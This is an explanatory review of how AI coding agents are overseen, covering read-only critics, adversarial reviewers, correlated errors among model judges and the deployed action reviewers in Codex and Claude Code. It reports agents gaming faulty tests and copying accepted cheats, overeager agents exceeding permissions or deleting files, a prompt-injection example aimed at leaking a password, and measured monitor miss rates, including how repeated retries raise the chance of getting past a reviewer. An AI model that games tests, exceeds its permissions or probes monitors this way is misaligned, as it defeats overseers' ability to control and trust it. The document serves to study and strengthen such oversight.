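GitHub's Rubber Duck, part of the command-line coding agent Copilot CLI, can inspect more than Anthropic's adviser. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it can read the project's files but can't edit them or run commands that change anything. The worker gives it a plan, some code or a set of tests. Rubber Duck replies with the problems it finds, how serious they are and how to fix them, and the worker decides what to do.

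Copilot's critic comes from a different model family than the worker, because models in the same family may make the same errors. The worker usually consults the critic after planning a large change, partway through complex work, after writing tests, or when it is stuck. The user can also request a critique. In either case, Copilot shows the user a summary of the critique instead of the full text, so if the worker misunderstands an objection, it may pass that misunderstanding on to the user.

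GitHub tested the arrangement on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large, difficult problems from open-source projects. With GPT-5.4 as its critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between its own score and that of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6:

(Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) ÷ (Opus alone − Sonnet alone) = 0.747.

This ratio can make a small gain look large. If Opus solved four more problems in every hundred than Sonnet, the critic would have helped Sonnet solve about three more. The critic helped more on problems that spanned at least three files and normally took 70 or more steps. It raised Sonnet's score by 3.8 per cent on those, and by 4.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

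GitHub's examples suggest why access to the files helps. In one project, the new code stopped saving a value that three other files still read, which would have broken email address confirmation. A critic that saw only the worker's transcript could have missed this if the worker had never opened those files. Other faults were visible in the new code itself, such as a loop that kept overwriting the same entry and dropped three of four categories from every search.

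In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one company's agent answer 20 questions about a real software project, on topics such as security, performance and missing tests. Another company's agent then criticised each answer but could not change it. Eight of the 20 critiques (40 per cent) contained at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer. Because there were so few questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 19 to 64 per cent.

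Codex made such a point about six of ten Claude answers, and Claude made one about two of ten Codex answers. This is weak evidence about which company's model is the better critic, because the two sets of answers differed in other ways and a single Claude model judged all the critiques. Nobody revised the answers, so the pilot can't show whether the comments would have improved them.

Xu and Chen also found that their software could record a review that had never properly taken place. In tests with artificial text, an early version accepted a clean verdict from a critic that had received only 1 per cent of the material. Later versions accepted well-formed verdicts from critic programs that had ended with an error. Xu and Chen discovered this fault during a follow-up study and set aside the study's first 25 observations, because they hadn't recorded which critics had failed. An orchestrator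 therefore needs to check that a no-tool overseer received all the material before treating a lack of objections as approval.

The read-only limits held when Xu and Chen tested them by explicitly telling the critics to write to disposable projects. Claude had no tools for writing, while Codex tried to write in all five of its trials and failed each time.

### Reviewers that argue before anyone edits

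Rubber Duck and Anthropic's adviser both bring in another model, but *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A worker writes a program, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic checks the reviewer's comments. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, during which no agent edits the program. The worker then revises it in response to the final review. The process repeats until the reviewer finds no faults and the critic agrees immediately.

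Qiu and Gill compared this method with simpler ones on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, the collection of programming problems that Xiang and colleagues also used:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No review | 77% |
| Worker criticises its own program | 77% |
| One reviewer | 77% |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% |
| Three reviewers and an agent that combines their reviews | 82% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% |

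A single reviewer that could only comment did not improve the worker's results. The reviewer and critic together helped the worker solve about ten more problems, even though all three agents used the same model. But the worker could revise its program several times with the reviewer and critic, and only once with one or two reviewers, so some of the gain may have come from the extra revisions.

The method did worse when Qiu and Gill scored the reviews directly. On SWE-PRBench, which compares a reviewer's comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers, a reviewer working alone had an F1 of 0.50, and a reviewer with a critic had 0.46. In one case the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded. Qiu and Gill then told the critic to say whether it had code to support each objection, and told the reviewer to answer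 objections with code. This raised F1 to 0.53. Because they had found the problem on the same 100 changes, the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects, the full method raised the share of issues solved from 71.6 to 75.2 per cent, or 18 more issues. It used about 4.5 times as much text. An overseer with no editing tools can still cause a harmful edit by asking a question. In one of the method's failures, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The worker changed the code to handle that case, which had nothing to do with the request, and the result failed the tests. The worker without a reviewer had passed them with a shorter change.

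### Reviewers that can hold up the work

Some overseers can't edit the work but still give binding verdicts on it. In *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer inspects the exact version the worker submitted and accepts or rejects it, but can't repair it. A separate program keeps the official record of progress and moves the work forward only if the task, the submitted version, the report and the review all carry matching identifiers.

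Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 20 software issues, with 30 minutes for each. An ordinary agent working alone solved 14 of 20. A worker with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and the full LoopSkill system solved 7 of 19. None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached official completion, not even the seven with a correct repair.

Record-keeping caused most of the problems. Eight runs stalled because of mismatched or badly formed reports, and six because of faulty identifiers or set-up requests. The review and record-keeping also used up part of the 30 minutes. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the reviewer should have been able to edit. The difference between the lone agent and the reviewed worker could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory because they cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing early results.

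*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes overseers with even less access, in a system that improves the instructions of other agents, mostly ones that review contracts. A critic diagnoses why an agent failed but may not suggest new wording. An optimiser drafts a change, and an auditor approves or rejects it. None of the three has tools. Only the orchestrator can apply a change and measure its effect, and its fixed checks override the auditor's approval.

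Over about 50 rounds, the orchestrator rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had lowered the agents' scores after the auditor approved them, and one of those reduced a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. The auditor had judged only the wording because it couldn't test the effects. Wahi doesn't report how many harmful changes the auditor rejected, so these figures don't give a miss rate. But they support the advice to make an overseer's approval necessary but not sufficient, since the orchestrator caught all six after measuring their effects.

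The auditor's objections may also teach the optimiser how to get past it. The optimiser can revise a rejected draft up to three times and remembers earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft passing on the third attempt may be better or may just suit this auditor.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) describes a monitor that can intervene directly. It is a small statistical model that measures how uncertain an agent is about its next action and estimates the team's chance of success. If the chance is too low, the system clears the agents' latest conversation and lets them try again. In a game where two agents share clues to identify a suspect, one restart raised the success rate of Qwen 2.5 72B from 59.8 to 70.1 per cent.

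Barbi and colleagues also varied the monitor and the intervention separately. The least accurate monitor reached only 62.0 per cent with the same power to restart. A good monitor that could reset only the uncertain agent's latest step reached 56.6 per cent, no better than having no monitor. An accurate warning therefore helped only when it led to an effective intervention. The experiments were games played by models from 2024 or earlier, though, and clearing a conversation can't undo a change a worker has already made to a database.

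### Second opinion, better model or missing tools

At least three things could explain the gains from advisers and critics. The worker may benefit from any second opinion. It may benefit because the other model is stronger or makes different mistakes. Or the restriction itself may help, for example by stopping the overseer from replacing code that works. The main comparisons mix these causes:

| Comparison with the worker alone | Change | Overseer's model | Could it edit? |
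|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus advises Sonnet | +2.7 points | Stronger | No |
| GitHub: GPT-5.4 criticises Sonnet | 74.7% of the gap to Opus | Different family | No |
| Qiu and Gill: one reviewer | 0 | Same | No |
| Qiu and Gill: reviewer and critic | +10 points | Same | No |
| Xiang and colleagues: Claude reviews Codex | +18.1 points | Different and stronger | Yes |
| Xiang and colleagues: Codex reviews Claude | −8.6 points | Different and weaker | Yes |
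| Xiang and colleagues: Codex reviews itself | +12.9 points | Same | Yes |
| Xiang and colleagues: Claude reviews itself | 0 | Same | Yes |

Review by the same model sometimes helps. Codex improved its programs considerably by reviewing them, but neither Claude's self-review nor the single reviewer in Qiu and Gill's experiment made a difference. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of its mistakes while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem and Codex took 39. If so, Codex might have gained as much by spending longer on its first draft, without a reviewer.

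Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to isolate the effect of using a different model for the second review. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The reviewers only had to list the errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 per cent.

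The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the apparent advantage of a mixed team may have come from GPT-5.4 being good at finding these errors, whether or not its mistakes differed from Claude's. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a fresh Claude session. The results from Anthropic and GitHub are even harder to interpret, because neither company reported testing a second copy of the worker's own model as the adviser or critic.

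The effect of the restriction is the least certain, because no comparison in the table varied whether the overseer could edit. Qiu and Gill's single reviewer, which could only comment, brought no improvement, while Codex gained 12.9 points when it could rewrite its own programs. But those experiments used different models, so editing rights may not explain the difference.

Wahi reports one case in which removing access clearly changed a result, though the restricted agents were the ones being tested, not their overseers. Agents that could read files found stored copies of the correct answers and scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases, but the same agents scored 68.1 per cent without tools in a cleaned workspace. The restriction made the test a fairer measure of the agents' ability to review contracts but didn't improve that ability.

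### The missing comparison

To measure the restriction's effect, researchers would have to give the same reviewer editing tools in some runs and not in others, keeping the drafts and file access the same. There seems to be no such published experiment. TeamBench compared two ways of forbidding edits, and Xiang and colleagues let all their reviewers rewrite.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that editing rights explain some of the damage Codex did to Claude's programs. Their instructions required every reviewer to submit a complete program, even if it had nothing to correct. In one case Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed. When Claude reviewed, it more often kept the original structure and repaired one detail. This impression comes from selected examples, and the researchers didn't count how often each model rewrote a program.

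A reviewer that had to describe the fault might have left the working method alone, or it might have led the worker to make the same bad change, as the unnecessary question did in Qiu and Gill's experiment. A restriction can also prevent good repairs, since a reviewer may know exactly what to change but explain it badly.

A useful experiment would need at least four versions. In the first, the reviewer comments and the worker revises. In the second, the reviewer edits without commenting. In the third, the reviewer writes comments and then makes the edits, which would show whether any benefit comes from having to state the fault or from leaving the repair to the worker. In the fourth, the worker revises its own draft without comments, which would measure how much a second attempt helps. Each version should include reviewers that are stronger and weaker than the worker, because Xiang and colleagues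 found very different results for the two.

The experiment would also need more problems than most of these studies used. Claude reviewing Codex had a solve rate 6.9 percentage points higher than Codex reviewing Claude, but the difference was not statistically significant with 116 problems. Researchers would need about 250 problems for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, if the results of the two versions differed on a similar share of problems.

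Until someone runs such a test, the case for removing an overseer's editing tools rests mainly on security and the separation of duties. Nobody has shown that removing them leads to better code, or measured how many good repairs it prevents. Scoring only the final program would also miss whether the people in charge learn what was wrong, which matters to them. Some people who run agent teams say that reviewers with editing rights fix faults without reporting them. Researchers could check this by counting how many of the faults each reviewer repairs are also reported.

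## Experiments on whether overseers judge independently

Taking away an overseer's editing tools doesn't change how it reads the worker's code. If both agents run on the same model, the overseer may misread a requirement the same way the worker did. Different models can share mistakes too, because companies train them on much of the same text or because both agents trust the same wrong comment in a file. If the worker and overseer make the same mistakes, separating their duties achieves much less.

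### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If their errors are correlated,

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12 per cent, three times as high as for independent checks.

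When one of these checks misses a fault, the other also misses it 60 per cent of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.20). This is often the relevant miss rate for an overseer, because many of the faults that reach it have already passed the worker's own checks. An experimenter who plants faults at random would measure a miss rate of only 20 per cent.

For larger panels, researchers often calculate how many independent judges the panel is worth:

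n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never make the panel equivalent to more than two independent judges.

### How often models share mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

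similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82 per cent of them by chance, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

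*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and more agreement between models from the same developer. According to Song, the models' errors matched about 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions with three wrong options each, where random errors would match a third of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and its majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single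 judge. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

Newer models are more accurate, but their mistakes overlap heavily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in 400 pairs. Each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

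In a wider comparison that included three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found a clearer benefit from switching to a different model family. The table applies these correlations to two checks that each miss 20 per cent of faults.

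| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Two Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| Leading models, different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 12.5% |

These judges were answering short questions, so their correlations may not apply to overseers looking for faults in an agent's work.

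Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. But the small models were wrong on about 34 per cent of pairs, compared with about 11 per cent for the leading models. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time, and two leading models about 5.3 per cent. The small model's extra mistakes cancel most of the benefit of its independence, and it would probably also object to much more good work.

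### Leniency towards similar models

Shared errors are especially harmful if they make an overseer approve bad work. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. They measured each model's accuracy separately with multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explained part of this, because the more similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it.

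In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, though the small model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. It marked 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's answers as correct, though the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on those questions.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this leniency makes a checker less useful. It calculated how much the share of correct answers would rise if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if 60 per cent of all answers and 80 per cent of accepted ones are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, checkers from other model families brought the largest gains and models checking themselves the smallest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking,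 the more often it accepted wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from checking their own work because they already do so while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of answers from Qwen3, a recent model family, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of answers from two older families.

Experiments often, but not always, find that judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranking answers to medical questions placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of such favouritism among its judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that researchers also have to separate bias from cases in which a model's own answers are better.

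Even an independent reviewer is of little use if it can't recognise faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review code that the same ten models had written for real Python projects. Each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. On average, the models were right 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

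### Mistakes from shared material

Agents can also share a mistake because they read the same thing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a test of code reviewers in which every model approved a faulty condition in the browser-testing tool Selenium. The reviewers read what the condition was supposed to do, in a code comment and in the description of the change, and accepted this without checking whether the condition did it. Only 8 per cent of their steps involved running code. One of the deployed reviewers described in the next section doesn't see the worker's explanations, which removes one source of misleading claims, but it still sees the comments in the code.

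A model's memory of its training data may mislead it in a similar way. Shen and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce the official repairs to Django from the problem descriptions alone. The model was more likely to accept wrong patches for problems whose repairs it recalled. The finding was exploratory, but it suggests that a reviewer can know the right repair and still fail to notice that a patch differs from it.

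### Cheating that spreads between workers

An overseer can also recognise a fault and still not stop other workers from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

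In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", but most copied it either way. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

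In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw those cheats copied them. The reviewer and the workers all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The same model recognised cheating as a reviewer and often cheated as a worker, so shared blind spots can't explain the copying.

Part of the explanation is probably that acceptance looked like permission, which some agents gave as their reason for cheating. Rejecting a cheat doesn't signal permission, but the cheat still shows other workers how to pass a test that their honest programs fail. Vaid's evidence fits both explanations.

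Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of them. The tasks were also unusual because no honest program could pass, so cheating may spread less in projects where honest work can succeed.

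The cheats were visible in the submitted code. Research on AI control suggests that a worker that intends to mislead is harder for a weaker monitor to catch.

### What a bare verdict can achieve

An overseer whose only power is a binding verdict can keep a cheat out of the finished product but can't remove it from files that other workers read. The orchestrator would have to do that, for example by storing rejected work where only its author can see it. Vaid recommends testing this but hasn't yet done so. He also advises labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because agents copied accepted cheats most often.

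Letting the overseer explain its objection to the whole team might help more than a label. In Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate sometimes posted a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After this warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when it was already marked as accepted. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the shared file, placed above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect. An overseer therefore needs to warn the team before anyone accepts the work, and where the workers will notice.

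A verdict without an explanation can still help the agent that receives it. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. Without feedback, the agents completed 51 per cent of the chains on average. When they were told only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair their work, they completed 59 per cent. This feedback came from hidden tests, so it was far more reliable than the models' own reviews.

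Occasional false alarms did little damage in a separate test with two models, where rejecting one in ten correct submissions at random lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points. One round of feedback naming the failed tests was about as effective as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed.

### Another family, a fresh session or different evidence

Some evidence supports choosing an overseer from another model family, as GitHub does with Rubber Duck. Lu and colleagues found that it made checking more useful, but they tested older models with at most 72 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for current overseers. *SynthAVE* found that it reduced shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such reduction among leading models. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), reviewers from two families each found faults in the same code that the other had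 missed, but nobody had run either family twice, so the difference could have been ordinary variation between runs.

In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, two Claude reviews in separate sessions shared an average of 52 per cent of the errors that either found, compared with 46 per cent for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. In one mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, so the second model added information, but less than an independent reviewer would have.

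Giving the overseer a fresh session is easy, but the measured benefit is small. In Song's data, Claude had an F1 of 0.27 when it reviewed its work in the conversation where it had written it, and 0.29 in a new session, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the review in the old conversation lowered F1 to 0.22, significantly worse than using a new session. A fresh session may do more to stop cheating from carrying over to later problems. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

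Giving the overseer different evidence seems the most promising remedy, because it can reveal faults that neither model could find from the original material. For example, checking the database can reveal silent write failures, and Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests improved results for models that could barely review code themselves. But new evidence helps only if the overseer uses it. Farrag let a coding agent run the programs it was reviewing. The agent accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18 per cent). In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so most of its tests gave no direct evidence about the original program.

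None of these experiments measured the error correlation between an overseer that reads the worker's code and one that relies on different evidence. A designer could estimate it by planting faults in finished work, running the two overseers separately, and counting how many faults each misses and how many both miss. The test should also include real faults that workers have overlooked, since planted ones may be easier for both overseers to find.

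## Two deployed reviewers that approve or block agents' actions

The overseers in OpenAI's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode both make binding decisions, but the two companies give them different evidence. Auto-review's overseer can read the results of the worker's tool calls and inspect files itself. Auto mode's overseer has no tools, and Anthropic hides what the worker writes and the results of its tool calls from the overseer.

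Both overseers judge whether the worker has permission to act, not how well it has done the job. In the payment example, neither would normally examine the weakened test, because both products let a worker edit files in its own project without review. The overseers matter when the worker tries something with wider consequences, such as deleting a shared database or sending data to an outside website.

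### Approval fatigue

Without such an overseer, the agent stops and asks the user. People who have approved dozens of harmless commands tend to stop reading new ones, which is known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than commands, unless the plans gave them more to disagree with.

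Frequent interruptions also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts disabled. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can do almost anything. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this mostly happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without the sandbox or Auto-review.

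An automated overseer therefore often replaces a distracted person or no check at all. Anthropic considers auto mode much better for people who would otherwise disable the prompts, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

### How Auto-review decides

Suppose the worker repairing the shop's payment code has read the planted comment in the forum sample and tries to post the server password in the public bug report. Codex would handle the attempt like this:

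1. The worker is running in a sandbox that blocks the connection, so it asks for permission to go outside.
2. Codex sends the request to the reviewer with a shortened transcript. This usually contains the user's messages, the worker's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results, but not the worker's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer can make read-only checks if something is missing, for example by opening a file that the command would upload. According to OpenAI, it rarely does.
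4. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason.
5. If it denies the request, Codex passes the reason to the worker and instructs it not to seek the same result by another route. The worker must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

The tool results might include the planted comment. Reading it could help the reviewer recognise the attack, but could also expose the reviewer to the same trick.

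OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run Codex with a reviewer that considers both how dangerous an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. The reviewer can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Codex also runs in a sandbox that staff can't turn off, and the company's network rules let it reach expected websites freely but require approval for unfamiliar ones.

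The first version had tighter limits than most agents. The code change *Add guardian approval MVP* placed the reviewer in a read-only sandbox and didn't let it request wider permissions. The reviewer also ignored the user's and the project's rules for approving commands, since those could have influenced its judgement or let its own commands through. It gave each action a risk score, and Codex approved the action only if the score was below 80. If the reviewer timed out, failed to start or returned an unreadable answer, Codex refused the action, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

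In March, a follow-up change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026), stopped Codex from passing the worker's own justification to the reviewer as raw context when the worker retried a blocked action. The reviewer still receives the sandbox's or network's reason for blocking the first attempt. OpenAI therefore also chose to keep some of the worker's arguments from its overseer, though it removed much less than Anthropic did.

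### How auto mode decides

Before the worker acts on the planted comment, a separate probe in Claude Code scans tool results for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a message warning the worker to treat the material as suspect. The probe only warns, so the worker may still try to post the password.

The program then decides whether the action needs review. Tools for reading and searching run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because users can inspect and undo them through version control. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the overseer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Users' rules approving particular commands still apply, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule approving every Python command.

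The classifier receives the user's messages, the worker's tool calls, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the worker. It doesn't receive the forum comment. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs such material, because sending a password to an outside site is wrong if the user never asked for it, whatever prompted the worker to try.

The decision has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the classifier reads the same material again, reasons about it and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

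Some prohibitions are absolute, including the one on sending secrets outside. Others don't apply if the user's message specifically describes the action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

When one agent gives a subagent a task, the instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where the user's message would normally be, so almost anything the subagent does looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's own words, and can block it. When the subagent returns its work, the classifier reviews the subagent's whole history of actions, because planted text could have hijacked the subagent partway through, but by then it can only attach a warning to the result. According to Anthropic,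 newer versions of Claude Code also have the classifier review messages between agents before delivery.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of overseer | Read-only | No-tool |
| What it reviews | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the permission rules | Most actions other than reading and editing project files |
| Worker's visible messages | Sees them | Does not see them |
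| Tool results | Sees relevant ones, shortened | Does not see them |
| Worker's hidden reasoning | Does not see it | Does not see it |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

### Limits on repeated denials

Both products let a worker continue after a denial, so one false alarm doesn't end a long job. But a worker that can keep trying will probably get something past an imperfect overseer. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43 per cent after three attempts and 84 per cent after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, since an overseer that rejects one version of a command will often reject the next, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

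When a worker reaches the limit, Codex ends the worker's current turn. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask. In Codex, the user can also approve a single retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied. Auto-review receives this approval but can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The products differ slightly when the reviewer returns no verdict. Claude Code denies the action, while Codex now distinguishes a timeout from a denial and tells the worker that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

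### The companies' own error rates

Trębacz and colleagues illustrated Auto-review's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, Codex would have asked the user about each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

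The sandbox handled most of these actions without a model judging them, so not all of the reduction in interruptions is due to the reviewer. The snapshot also gives no error rate, because it includes no separate judgement of which of the 720 actions were harmful.

OpenAI measured misses using mostly synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, in which a worker exceeds its permission while trying to help, and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that attempted to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including injections that attempted destructive deletions or data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of these additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

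To measure false alarms, Auto-review was tested on a sample of actions that real users had approved, and it approved 99.1 per cent of them. But if the users were approving almost everything, some of the remaining 0.9 per cent may have been dangerous actions that the users missed.

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 give the effect of each stage:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
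|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. A company more concerned about missing overeager actions than about interrupting harmless ones could in principle use only the first stage, but it would then block about one harmless action in twelve.

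The 17 per cent miss rate is the most realistic of these because the actions came from actual work. It is also imprecise, since with only 52 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

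In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone could produce that many denials, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions auto mode stopped.

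### Hiding the worker's text and restoring other context

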